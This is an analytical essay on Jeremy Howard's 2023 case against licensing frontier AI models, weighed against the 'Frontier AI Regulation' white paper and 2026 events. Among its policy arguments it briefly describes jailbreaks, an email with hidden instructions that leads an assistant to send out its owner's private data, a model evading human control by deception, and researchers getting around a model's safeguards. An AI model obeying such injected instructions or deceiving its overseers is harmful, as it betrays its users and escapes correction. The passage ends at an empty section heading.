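# Jeremy Howard's "Age of Dislightenment" argument against licensing powerful AI models

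## The essay and the white paper it answered

Jeremy Howard's 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argues against rules that would make developers show that a powerful AI model is safe, or get a government license, before they build or release it. Howard argues that if AI does become powerful enough to threaten society, such rules would leave it in the hands of a few companies, fail to keep it from thieves and rival states, and leave everyone else unable to defend themselves. He thinks it is safer to develop models openly and place legal duties on the people who use them. He uses "Dislightenment" to mean a reversal of the Enlightenment. Western societies once took the risk of giving ordinary people education, the vote and technology, and he fears that a frightened society would now give control back to an elite.

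Howard is a data scientist who co-founded fast.ai, a research institute that tries to make deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, easier for outsiders to use. His essay criticizes *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) that also appeared in July 2023 and that he shortens to FAR.

### Models, weights and access

Anderljung and colleagues use "foundation model" to mean a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 are familiar examples. Their training starts with predicting the next piece of text, and the resulting systems can translate, summarize, write code and answer questions on almost anything. The white paper is about frontier models, which are highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose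 "could" because many of the proposed checks have to happen before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous.

Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine what output the model gives for an input. Weights do nothing alone, according to a guide to model components in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). But anyone who also has the code for the model's structure can run the model, or fine-tune it (train it further on new data), with very little computing power. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest models now take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, and therefore expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

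Howard's argument depends on who holds a model's weights. A person with full access has a copy and can run it without restriction, study its inner workings and retrain it, while a person with service access can only send requests through an interface that the model's owner controls. ChatGPT was such an interface to GPT-4, and Howard describes this kind of service as "a small window into the full model".

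An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, which gives the world full access to it. Howard and many others call this "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two terms in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They define an open-source model as one released with its essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation, under terms that let anyone use and modify it for any purpose. Tse and colleagues note that most leading models described as open source don't meet this standard, because their developers withhold the training data and the software that produced the weights. They also stress that the owner of a closed model can open it later, but nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

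### What the white paper proposed

The white paper has twenty-four authors from universities, think tanks, a law firm and several AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim. Howard points out the company ties, as do Anderljung, Schuett and Trager in a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, where they call the suspicion of industry bias "healthy".

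Anderljung and colleagues were concerned about severe dangers, such as a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, or one that evades human control by deception. They did not think any model in use in mid-2023 had such capabilities, but they thought it prudent for regulators to assume that the next generation might. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would cope badly if it did.

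"Frontier AI Regulation" calls the first the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as its developer adds data and computing power, but particular skills can appear abruptly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though it acknowledges that other researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Developers also can't test for every ability in advance, because users keep finding new ones after release. Telling a language model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers considerably, and a model that can use a search engine or a calculator can do things it can't do alone.

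The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users "jailbreak" them by finding wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an innocent-looking email that make an AI assistant reading it send out its owner's private data. Often the harm depends on a context that the developer never sees, since a propagandist can write disinformation with the same copywriting skill that a company uses for its internal communications.

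The white paper also describes the Proliferation Problem. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, and running one cost vastly less, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could make one. Capabilities spread when a developer publishes a model's weights, a competitor reproduces the result, or somebody steals the weights. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Reproducing a result takes longer, but according to the white paper, DeepMind had a model that beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests only about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

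Anderljung and colleagues propose three "building blocks". The first is a process for writing safety standards that involves outside experts, academics and consumer representatives as well as companies. The second is visibility for regulators, through disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection. The third is a way to make developers comply.

Anderljung and colleagues outline standards under which a developer would assess each model for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine it, and then choose a form of release that fits the risk. In their examples, a chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions could be released without special restrictions, but a developer should not release a model able to design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture, and should consider deleting it. They call open release an important public good in general, but suggest that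 developers of frontier models hold back potentially dangerous capabilities until they can show that deployment is safe.

Licensing is the strictest of several options in the third building block, compliance. Companies could certify themselves voluntarily, but Anderljung and colleagues expect that to be insufficient for frontier models. A supervisory authority could name offenders publicly, fine them or bar them from the market, but only after a violation. Licensing would require companies to get permission beforehand, as governments already do in aviation, banking, power generation and drug manufacturing.

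The white paper separates two kinds of license. A license to deploy would work like the approval of a new drug. The developer would show that the model meets the safety standards and could then release it widely. A license to develop would apply before training and might require security against theft and a prior risk assessment. The main reason for it is that a model can leak or do damage before its official release. Anderljung and colleagues concede that approval at the development stage is less common, but they cite the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens as American precedents. They suggest subsidies so that smaller organizations can afford to comply.

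"Frontier AI Regulation" heavily qualifies its case for licensing. It says licensing "is only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and that applying it to the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. In a shorter summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager say the right regime "may even include licensing requirements", and their open questions include whether licensing was warranted or feasible at that point.

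Howard quotes some of this conditional wording but then treats licensing as something the white paper proposes, so a reader who knew only his essay would think it more central than it is. This weakens his case only a little. He objects to every rule that tries to make the model itself safe rather than its uses, and the white paper's basic standards are such rules whether or not anyone needs a license. He was also right about which way some of its authors leaned. Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI catastrophe write, found the white paper too weak and its support for licensing halfhearted. Anderljung replied there that something like licensing did seem necessary for deployment, and ideally also for decisions to train especially risky models. He added that papers with many co-authors often end up with weaker recommendations.

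Shahar Avin, another of the 24, published *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* (2023), a personal draft of how the mechanisms might fit together, and asked readers for criticisms and alternatives.

### How the essay came about

Howard's essay began before the white paper came out, as a red-team review, an exercise borrowed from computer security in which someone attacks a plan to find its weak points. Anderljung and Jade Leung of OpenAI, both lead authors, agreed to the exercise and gave Howard pre-release versions. Howard says he discussed the issues with more than 70 experts and looked at over 300 academic papers, collaborating closely with the entrepreneur Eric Ries. Yonadav Shavit, a co-author of the white paper, helped him sharpen his critique of it, and Anderljung and colleagues thank Howard in their acknowledgements. Howard says he has seen nobody address the gap in power between full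 access and service access, which is a little ungenerous, since the white paper warns in its closing pages that licensing could centralize power.

The review grew into an essay on regulating model development in general after the European Parliament produced its own version of the EU AI Act, the European Union's broad law on artificial intelligence. Parliament approved that version on June 14, 2023, before negotiations over the final law (Peters, 2023, *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version*). The major addition was foundation models, which the proposals defined by their broad training data, generality of output and adaptability to many tasks, as Inside Privacy reported in *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. A new Article 28b placed duties on their providers. The law firm Sidley stressed in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise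 Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that a model would not count as high-risk merely because it was a foundation model, so the Act's heaviest obligations would not apply to it automatically.

Howard liked the draft's rules for high-risk applications and its disclosure requirements, but he feared that the Act "may effectively ban open source foundation models". Instead, the text negotiators agreed on exempts open foundation models from some of its obligations, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024).

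The essay's page is dated July 10, 2023, but its web address contains the digits 2023-11-07, which look like a date in November. The address probably puts the day before the month, which would make it July 11. Marginal Revolution recommended the essay in a July 2023 blog post, *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment*, and the bibliography of *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* records a visit to the page on September 26, so the essay was online before November.

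Some of the essay's thinking had appeared several weeks earlier, on May 30, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which Howard wrote with the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. They were responding to a one-sentence statement in which a group of AI researchers and executives called it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The three argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would become dangerous well before any rogue AI did. They wrote that the greatest risks from technology have historically come from the people who control it and use it to gather wealth and power. In their view, the industry leaders who signed the statement were well placed to do this, and the regulations those leaders were calling for would strengthen their position further.

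Howard keeps this suspicion in the July essay but uses it to make a different argument. In May the three authors doubted that extinction deserved priority over harms already under way, and they wanted institutions that apply the precautionary principle to AI. In July Howard grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may become as powerful as those warning about it believe, and he asks regulators to be cautious because he thinks their mistakes may be impossible to undo.

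Howard sets out two possible futures. In one, AI stops improving before it can threaten society. The white paper's rules would then be unnecessary at worst, and might lead to some regulatory capture, the bending of a regulator to the interests of the companies it regulates. "That would be a shame, but we can live with it," he writes. His argument is about the other future, in which AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history. It has five steps:

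1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, because its holder can turn it to any purpose.
2. Rules that demand such a guarantee therefore leave the public with service access only.
3. The few who keep full access gain overwhelming power over everyone else.
4. Control of development fails anyway, because outsiders can steal weights or train models of their own.
5. Regulating use and keeping models open is therefore safer than controlling who may develop them.

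## The claim that licensing would concentrate power

Howard argues that foundation models are general-purpose devices, like pens and computers. Nobody can make a pen that can't write a blackmail threat, or a computer that its owner can't use to email one. He concludes that a developer who has to guarantee that a model will do no harm can't let anyone else have it, and can only offer access to it as a service.

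The company's own staff keep full access. They can fine-tune the model, edit its weights and study its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. According to Howard, no major commercial model came with its weights in July 2023, and only older, weaker ones offered fine-tuning and access to activations. OpenAI planned to offer some of these features for GPT-4, but by then it would have had them to itself for more than a year.

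Howard expects a year's lead to compound, because whoever has the best model can use it to help build a better one. Google had already used AI to design better neural networks and better ways of training them, and researchers were training new models on the output of existing ones. Howard expects the growing lead to result in higher prices and less innovation. He also expects less safety, because society would depend on a few companies with a financial incentive to take risks.

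Howard thinks licensing would make this worse because a newcomer would need permission before building anything as good as the best existing model. He believes the board granting that permission would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". Companies would have a strong incentive to capture the board, which would know less about the models than the companies it regulated. He expects people who crave power to seek jobs both at the AI companies and in the government departments that make these decisions.

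The last step in Howard's argument is a historical claim that when a small group becomes vastly more powerful than everyone else, the people who most want power end up controlling it, and only violence can undo the gap. He adds that even violence might not work against advanced AI and the surveillance needed to enforce licensing. To support this, he quotes John F. Kennedy on peaceful and violent revolution, but he gives no historical cases, and Britain's gradual extension of the vote by acts of Parliament is a fairly obvious counterexample. The rest of the argument doesn't need this claim, since a permanent gap in power would be bad even if nobody fought over it.

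A more serious problem comes near the start of the argument, because Anderljung and colleagues don't ask for a guarantee of harmlessness. For a model with no discovered severe risks but much remaining uncertainty, they suggest careful monitoring and limits on who may receive the weights. If no clear evidence of severe risk emerges after, say, 12 months, the model could move to the unrestricted category. So under the white paper's proposal, the public would be limited to service access for only some models, and for some of those only temporarily. Howard can reply that 12 months is a long time if the lead compounds, but then his conclusion depends on how fast it compounds.

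### The two-case frame

Howard describes two possible futures, and licensing looks like a bad choice in both. It would be wasteful but tolerable if AI stalls, and disastrous if AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

Some of the dangers that worried Anderljung and colleagues don't fit either case. AI might stop well short of superintelligence but still be able to help a small group design a pandemic pathogen. The owner of such a model wouldn't rule the world, so Howard's fear about power applies only weakly. He would presumably treat this as a case where AI stalls, and he thinks existing approaches based on liability are enough for such cases. But the threat of a lawsuit or a prison sentence does little to stop someone willing to start a pandemic.

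Howard also assumes that overwhelmingly powerful AI will serve whoever has it. But a model that evaded human control by deception, a risk the white paper describes, would be dangerous no matter who had it. The number of groups training such models would then matter more than how evenly people shared the power, since each group would add another chance of a mistake. Howard mentions the possibility of an AI takeover, but mainly as a striking idea that could frighten people into hasty rules.

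This doesn't show that licensing would help, since two or three licensed companies racing each other might lose control of a model sooner than a larger number of cautious ones. But Howard can't win the argument just by listing his two cases. He has to compare the harm from concentrated power with the harm from giving more people a technology that may be uncontrollable or easy to misuse. He also needs his later claim that outsiders will steal or copy powerful models anyway, because if licensing did keep dangerous models away from most attackers, that would be a large benefit to weigh against the concentration of power.

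### What the white paper had already said

In the white paper's section on uncertainties, Anderljung and colleagues propose remedies that seem to weaken Howard's complaint that nobody had addressed his problem. They want regulators to be able to stop abuses of market dominance, and governments to support wide access to low-risk, high-benefit systems. They also warn that corrupt or authoritarian governments, or narrow political interests, could abuse the power to decide who develops AI.

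Anderljung and colleagues discuss regulatory capture in the same section, explaining that regulators need expertise held mostly by the companies. Earlier in the paper, they suggest standard protections, such as rotating staff and making former regulators wait before working for a company they regulated. They add that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when regulators are competent, and that the people designing it should actively combat this.

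The white paper's treatment of this claim is fairly thin. On government abuse, it mostly raises questions, such as where to put the authority and what minimum powers it needs. It also answers a different point from Howard's, which is about full access. Competition law can stop a company from overcharging for its service or shutting out a rival, and wide access to low-risk systems would give the public many useful tools, but neither would let anyone outside the company work with the most capable model without restrictions. Under the white paper's remedies, the people Howard calls "have-nots" would get better and cheaper services, but still not full access to the most capable models.

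On one point the white paper comes closer to Howard's worry than he acknowledges. Anderljung and colleagues observe that companies use models internally before release, and that a company might never release a model and instead use it to develop intellectual property. They give this as a reason to license development as well as deployment. Howard thinks a development license would lock in the insiders' advantage, but it is also one of the few proposed tools that would let a government limit what insiders do with a model nobody else has.

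Cullen O'Keefe, another of the paper's lead authors, answered the charge of neglect in later forum comments, saying that the paper acknowledges each of Howard's major points. He added that his first main publication in the field was about the risk of advanced AI centralizing power too much, and agreed that the white paper should have said more about that risk. He still saw a good case for some forms of licensing. He thought Howard objected because he found the whole idea morally outrageous, and that Howard had not considered what the right policy would be if some AI system did turn out to resemble an atomic bomb.

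Another participant in that exchange had returned to a recording of a July 2023 webinar with Howard and some of the authors. The participant now felt far more sympathetic to Howard and found the authors' rebuttals unconvincing, but had only skimmed the recording and held this opinion tentatively. This is one listener's change of mind, so O'Keefe's concession is better evidence that the paper gave the subject too little space.

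### Concentration without a license

Howard's own description of 2023 shows that AI was already concentrated without licensing. Large companies in the United States and China had trained all the most powerful models. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million and noted that the startup Inflection AI had raised $1.3 billion and planned to spend most of it on chips. He also describes how Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centers, and uses data from its products to improve its models, which improve the products and bring in more data.

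Anderljung and colleagues partly rely on the same fact. They say their proposals assume that highly capable models will keep requiring large amounts of resources, so there will be few enough developers to regulate. If millions of people could train such models, they would consider a different approach.

Licensing would add to a concentration of power that money and computing power have already produced. It wouldn't directly affect a university that can't afford to train a frontier model, but it would affect well-funded newcomers, who would have to wait for permission, and developers who wanted to publish their weights. The effect on publication matters more to Howard's argument, because published weights are the main way that people who can't pay for training get full access to a model.

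How much the public would lose from licensing depends on which models companies would otherwise publish. Howard says the best open models of July 2023 were about as good as the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones and worse than GPT-4 or Claude. The leading companies were already choosing to keep their best weights private, so a rule against publishing them would not have reduced public access. The public would lose access if the license also covered somewhat less capable models, which other developers did want to release.

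### The feedback loop in 2026

Howard returned to the feedback loop in a June 2026 Twitter thread that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. He suggested an "easy solution" for people who want to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. He accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of doing the reverse by using its top model for frontier research and saying it would sabotage others who tried to do the same.

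Howard added that he doesn't want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. His proposal is a challenge to those who do want a slowdown. His claim that the frontier would "by definition" not advance under it is too strong, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to the rival instead of the previous leader. Labs might take turns leading, so the proposal would probably do more to prevent a lasting monopoly than to slow AI down. It also requires less openness than he argued for in his 2023 essay, since outsiders could use a model for research through a service without ever having its weights.

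Better evidence about the loop came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Its team examined computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and internal performance data for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

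Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the comparison covers March 2024 to October 2025 and notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The estimate is rough. Lorica reports 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models.

Howard was right that better AI would help a leading company build AI faster, and this happened without any development license. The evidence that this concentrates power is weaker. Anthropic working faster doesn't mean its lead over OpenAI or Google is growing, since they also have strong models to help them. The figures also don't separate the benefit of having the weights from the benefit of using a good model, which paying customers can do too.

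METR's report supports Howard more clearly on what outsiders can know. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That may be a sensible precaution, but the public has to take much of the assessment on trust. It also implies that Anthropic thinks its inside knowledge would help rivals catch up.

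Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a small version of the restraint Howard had proposed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes the promise that, for 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making future AI more capable. Häggström thinks this is absurdly little. He supposes there will be six more generations of Claude, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

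It also does little about the imbalance of power, because the 14 days start when training ends and outsiders usually have to wait for the release. Outside experts and government bodies spent weeks testing the safeguards on one Anthropic model before its launch in June 2026. With a delay that long, the 14 days could end before any customer had used the model, and Anthropic would still be the first to use it for research.

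In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also calls for legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, that Anthropic's support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. A leading developer proposing rules for its own industry is the situation Howard warned about, but it isn't yet capture. The rules would constrain Anthropic too, although a speed limit that slowed every lab equally would preserve the leading lab's position.

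Outside evaluators with employee-like access are a partial answer to Howard, though his essay doesn't consider them. Anthropic has already begun working with some. They could tell the public more about what a company is doing with its best models without anyone publishing the weights. But they wouldn't share in the power those models give, so they would help with secrecy much more than with inequality.

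### The order to suspend access to Fable and Mythos

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, as Reuters' *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

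The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Reuters noted that earlier controls had focused on chips and the tools of AI, not on access to AI itself. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

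On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic would no longer need an export license, and in exchange the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick also wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models, along with computing power to test them.

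This is the closest that events in 2026 came to the licensing board Howard feared. Officials decided who could use a leading model, issued an order that gave the company no specific details of their concern, and negotiated with the company the terms for restoring access. Selected American organizations got their access back before the public did. But the government used export powers it already had, not a law like the one Anderljung and colleagues proposed, with published safety standards and outside experts. The absence of an AI licensing law therefore didn't protect anyone from this kind of control.

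The episode also shows that a dispute can cut off customers who depend on service access. They lost the models overnight, while anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept running it. Howard would count that as a reason to prefer open weights. But Anderljung and colleagues want developers to be able to withdraw a model quickly if it proves dangerous, and they give this as a reason not to publish weights until doing so seems safe enough.

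Howard also predicted that groups with full access could become more powerful than any state. In June 2026 Anthropic complied with the government's order, though it thought the government was wrong. The company still says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Howard's objection would apply to that process too, because someone would still have to run it.

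## The claim that control of development fails, and regulating use instead

Howard thinks licensing would also fail at its main purpose of keeping dangerous models away from people who would misuse them. Outsiders could steal the weights, pay for a training run of their own, or link their home computers and train a model together. He concludes that governments should regulate what people do with models and leave development alone.

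### Theft, copying and private training runs

A model's weights are just numbers, so a thief who gets one copy can share it for free. Howard expects people to get that copy through blackmail, bribery or tricking employees. Anderljung and colleagues also expect that as models become strategically important, well-resourced adversaries will make more sophisticated attempts to steal them. Their example of a leak, Meta's LLaMA, is weak evidence about theft from a company that keeps its weights private, because Meta had already given the weights to outside researchers.

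The danger of theft is also an argument for licensing. Smith (2024) points out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a rule applying only at deployment would miss a model that a rival state steals from an insecure data center during training. He suggests licenses could require secure facilities, limits on who can access the weights, and programs to catch disloyal insiders. Howard is surely right that no security is perfect, but he doesn't consider whether mandatory security would prevent more thefts than voluntary security does.

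Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training their own model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and it requires only access to the service. Anderljung and colleagues mention Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made for less than $600 by fine-tuning LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model. Later research suggested that the method didn't match the larger model's capabilities. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July 2026 letter from 235 companies that defends distillation as a widely used technique. Anthropic responded by calling for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Distillation helps Howard's case because even a restricted service lets users copy some of what its owner wants to keep.

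Howard estimates that training a frontier model, rather than stealing one, would cost about $100 million. He gives the annual revenue of the smallest company on the Global 2000 list as $7 billion, so training a model would cost it 1.4% of that. In a footnote, he considers costs rising to $1.3 billion, the amount Inflection had raised, or 19% of that revenue, and says hundreds of companies could still pay.

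The price has probably risen beyond that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a one-gigawatt data center, enough for a frontier run, would cost about $30 billion. If the equipment lasts four years and training takes 100 days, one run uses up about $2 billion of that investment, not counting electricity, staff and earlier experiments. This rough figure is 29% of the revenue of Howard's example company. The world's largest companies and many governments could still afford such a run.

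A follower might save money by learning from the leaders and running fewer experiments. Epoch AI looked for this in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, but the evidence was inconclusive.

A company could get around a deployment license by paying to train a model and letting its own staff use it, but not a development license, which would apply before training began. The company would also struggle to hide a data center that uses a gigawatt of power.

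### Training over the internet

In 2023 Howard wrote that the world had more computing power deployed for games than for AI. Games and AI training use the same kind of chip, the GPU, so he suggested that gamers could install a small program to help train open models. Volunteers had already lent their computers to Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins.

The main obstacle is slow communication. Chips in a data center constantly exchange updates over very fast links. Epoch AI calculates that training a model like DeepSeek v3 with the simplest method and a typical home upload speed would take 5,000 years. Researchers get around this by letting each computer work alone for longer and by compressing what it sends.

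Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used both methods to train a model with 72 billion parameters, or weights. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and an automatic system scored each contribution. The finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have enjoyed using it in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. There were only about 20 participants, and each had at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-center chips rather than gaming hardware.

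Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, came closer to what Howard had in mind. Over 40 days, 330 contributing machines, most with consumer GPUs, trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, at 63% of the efficiency of a data center. Each machine held only part of the model, so contributing didn't give anyone the full access that Howard wants for the public. The run also relied on a gatekeeper program that admitted new machines and monitoring services hosted by the company Pluralis, so a regulator could have ordered the company to stop the run.

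Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* describes a later run that also split the model between participants, at the hundred-billion-parameter scale. The company sees no practical way to train a frontier model over the internet if every participant has to hold a whole copy of it.

The table compares the size of several training runs with the 3 × 10²⁷ arithmetic operations that Epoch AI thinks a gigawatt data center could perform in one run. The first three figures use the standard approximation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (fragments of text) used in training. Marin is an open project training a 535-billion-parameter model in the conventional way, on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). Its figure counts only the 23 billion parameters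 that are active for each token.

| Training run | Operations | Times smaller than a gigawatt-site run |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² | 120,000 |
| Covenant-72B, pooled data-center chips | 4.8 × 10²³ | 6,300 |
| Marin, donated computing power | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
| Folding@home at its peak speed, if sustained for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 150 |

Anderljung and colleagues suggest 10²⁶ operations as a possible threshold for regulation. Everything in the table falls below it, so in 2026 the models people train over the internet are too small to need the proposed license. Howard's idea was more plausible when he wrote, because Folding@home's peak capacity could have trained a model of GPT-4's generation. Internet training has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to catch up this decade.

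A fixed threshold would become less useful over time, though. Anderljung and colleagues note that better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, and that someone could further train an open model that was just below the threshold. If millions of people could build frontier models, they would consider putting more effort into regulating use and defending against dangerous uses, which is close to Howard's approach. On this point, they disagree with Howard mostly about whether that many people can already build such models.

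### Foreign rivals and the chips they need

A foreign company could also build a similar model and publish its weights, which an American license couldn't prevent. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that others commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years, even when the original developer offered access only through a service. This supports Howard's view that capabilities spread even if no one steals the weights.

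But training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which governments can restrict. Smith suggests licensing the data centers as well as the developers. In his example, Microsoft would need approval to host frontier training, and OpenAI would apply for a license to train a model in one of the approved data centers. Such a rule could also cover a foreign developer that rented American computing power, but not one that had enough chips at home.

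### Surveillance and bombed data centers

Howard argues that control would require surveillance features in every chip, because anyone who wanted to avoid the rules would buy from a manufacturer that left those features out. He quotes an earlier paper by Shavit, the white paper co-author who helped him with his critique, in which Shavit wrote that complete enforcement through hardware would mean policing people's personal computers, which he considered ethically unacceptable. Howard replies that central control can't work without such policing. He also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, who had proposed airstrikes on unauthorized data centers. Howard concludes that global surveillance and bombing are the only way to ensure the compliance the white paper wants. His argument applies equally to an enforced pause in AI development.

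Howard may be right about perfect compliance, but a licensing system could be useful without it. Tax authorities collect most of what people owe without watching every transaction. Epoch AI thinks governments can regulate frontier training fairly easily as long as it happens in a few companies' large data centers. The training runs in the table suggest that a regulator could ignore home computers for now.

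Foreign governments are a bigger problem, since a license binds only developers within its jurisdiction. Willison reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories evidently think these tools don't exist yet. This supports Howard's view that a pause would be hard to enforce, but it doesn't show that bombing is the only option. Chip controls and treaties are less extreme options, and nobody has tried them on this scale. A long pause would also be harder to maintain than a short one, because better algorithms would keep reducing the computing power needed to break it.

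### A monopoly that leaks

Howard says both that licensing would give a few companies a monopoly and that their models would get out anyway. He reconciles these claims by saying that the models would reach the rich and the unscrupulous but not the general public. His "haves" include big companies, governments and organized crime, along with anyone who gets the weights from a friend or a hacker site. Everyone else would have only the restricted service.

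How well this works depends on how much leaks. If hackers posted every frontier model where anyone could download it, the people without access would mostly be those who chose to obey the law. Universities still couldn't openly do research on stolen models, and startups couldn't build businesses on them, but the gap in power that Howard fears would be much smaller. It would also be smaller if hundreds of companies could afford their own models, as his cost example suggests they could.

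Howard's argument is more convincing if leaks are occasional. A few companies and states would have the newest models, spies and some criminals would have slightly older ones, and the public would have neither. This could happen because licensing can easily stop a company from publishing weights, which is done openly, but can't so easily stop theft. Licensing would then keep models from the people least likely to misuse them. But it would also keep them from many criminals, and Howard doesn't estimate how many.

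### Regulating use

Howard would put legal duties on people who build a model into a system, especially in a high-risk field such as medicine. He relies mainly on liability, which falls on the person who does harm with a general-purpose tool and usually not on its maker, unless the maker was negligent or directly contributed. He would also require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and in some cases to undergo safety checks and audits first. He also wants to protect the infrastructure itself. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he says, securing all such printers would be a big job, but much smaller than restricting the world's computers.

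Protecting infrastructure is the strongest part of this plan, because a secured DNA printer is safer whether an attacker's model is licensed, stolen or foreign. Anderljung and colleagues also support this, and say DNA synthesis companies should screen orders for worrying sequences. Howard argues that AI could identify the infrastructure that needs protection, since an AI must be able to identify a target to attack it. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defenders haven't fixed yet.

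Liability works best on companies and professionals whom a court can identify and punish. Anderljung and colleagues point out that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are harder to regulate.

Howard's plan also goes beyond regulating use. He suggests requiring developers to disclose how they built their models and datasets, like nutrition labels on food. Requiring an audit before someone connects AI to a power station would be a form of advance permission. He accepts both kinds of rule as long as they don't require anyone to make the model itself safe.

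Howard bases this distinction on the premise that a model can't hurt anyone until someone uses it. He says a model only turns some numbers into other numbers, so developing one can't be harmful.

Anderljung and colleagues want regulation to begin before release, because a model could be stolen or used internally by then. Howard could rightly reply that a stolen model does no harm until the thief uses it. But the law may not be able to reach a foreign thief, while it can reach the developer who failed to protect the weights. So even if all the harm comes from use, it can make sense to regulate the developer.

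### Accidents during testing

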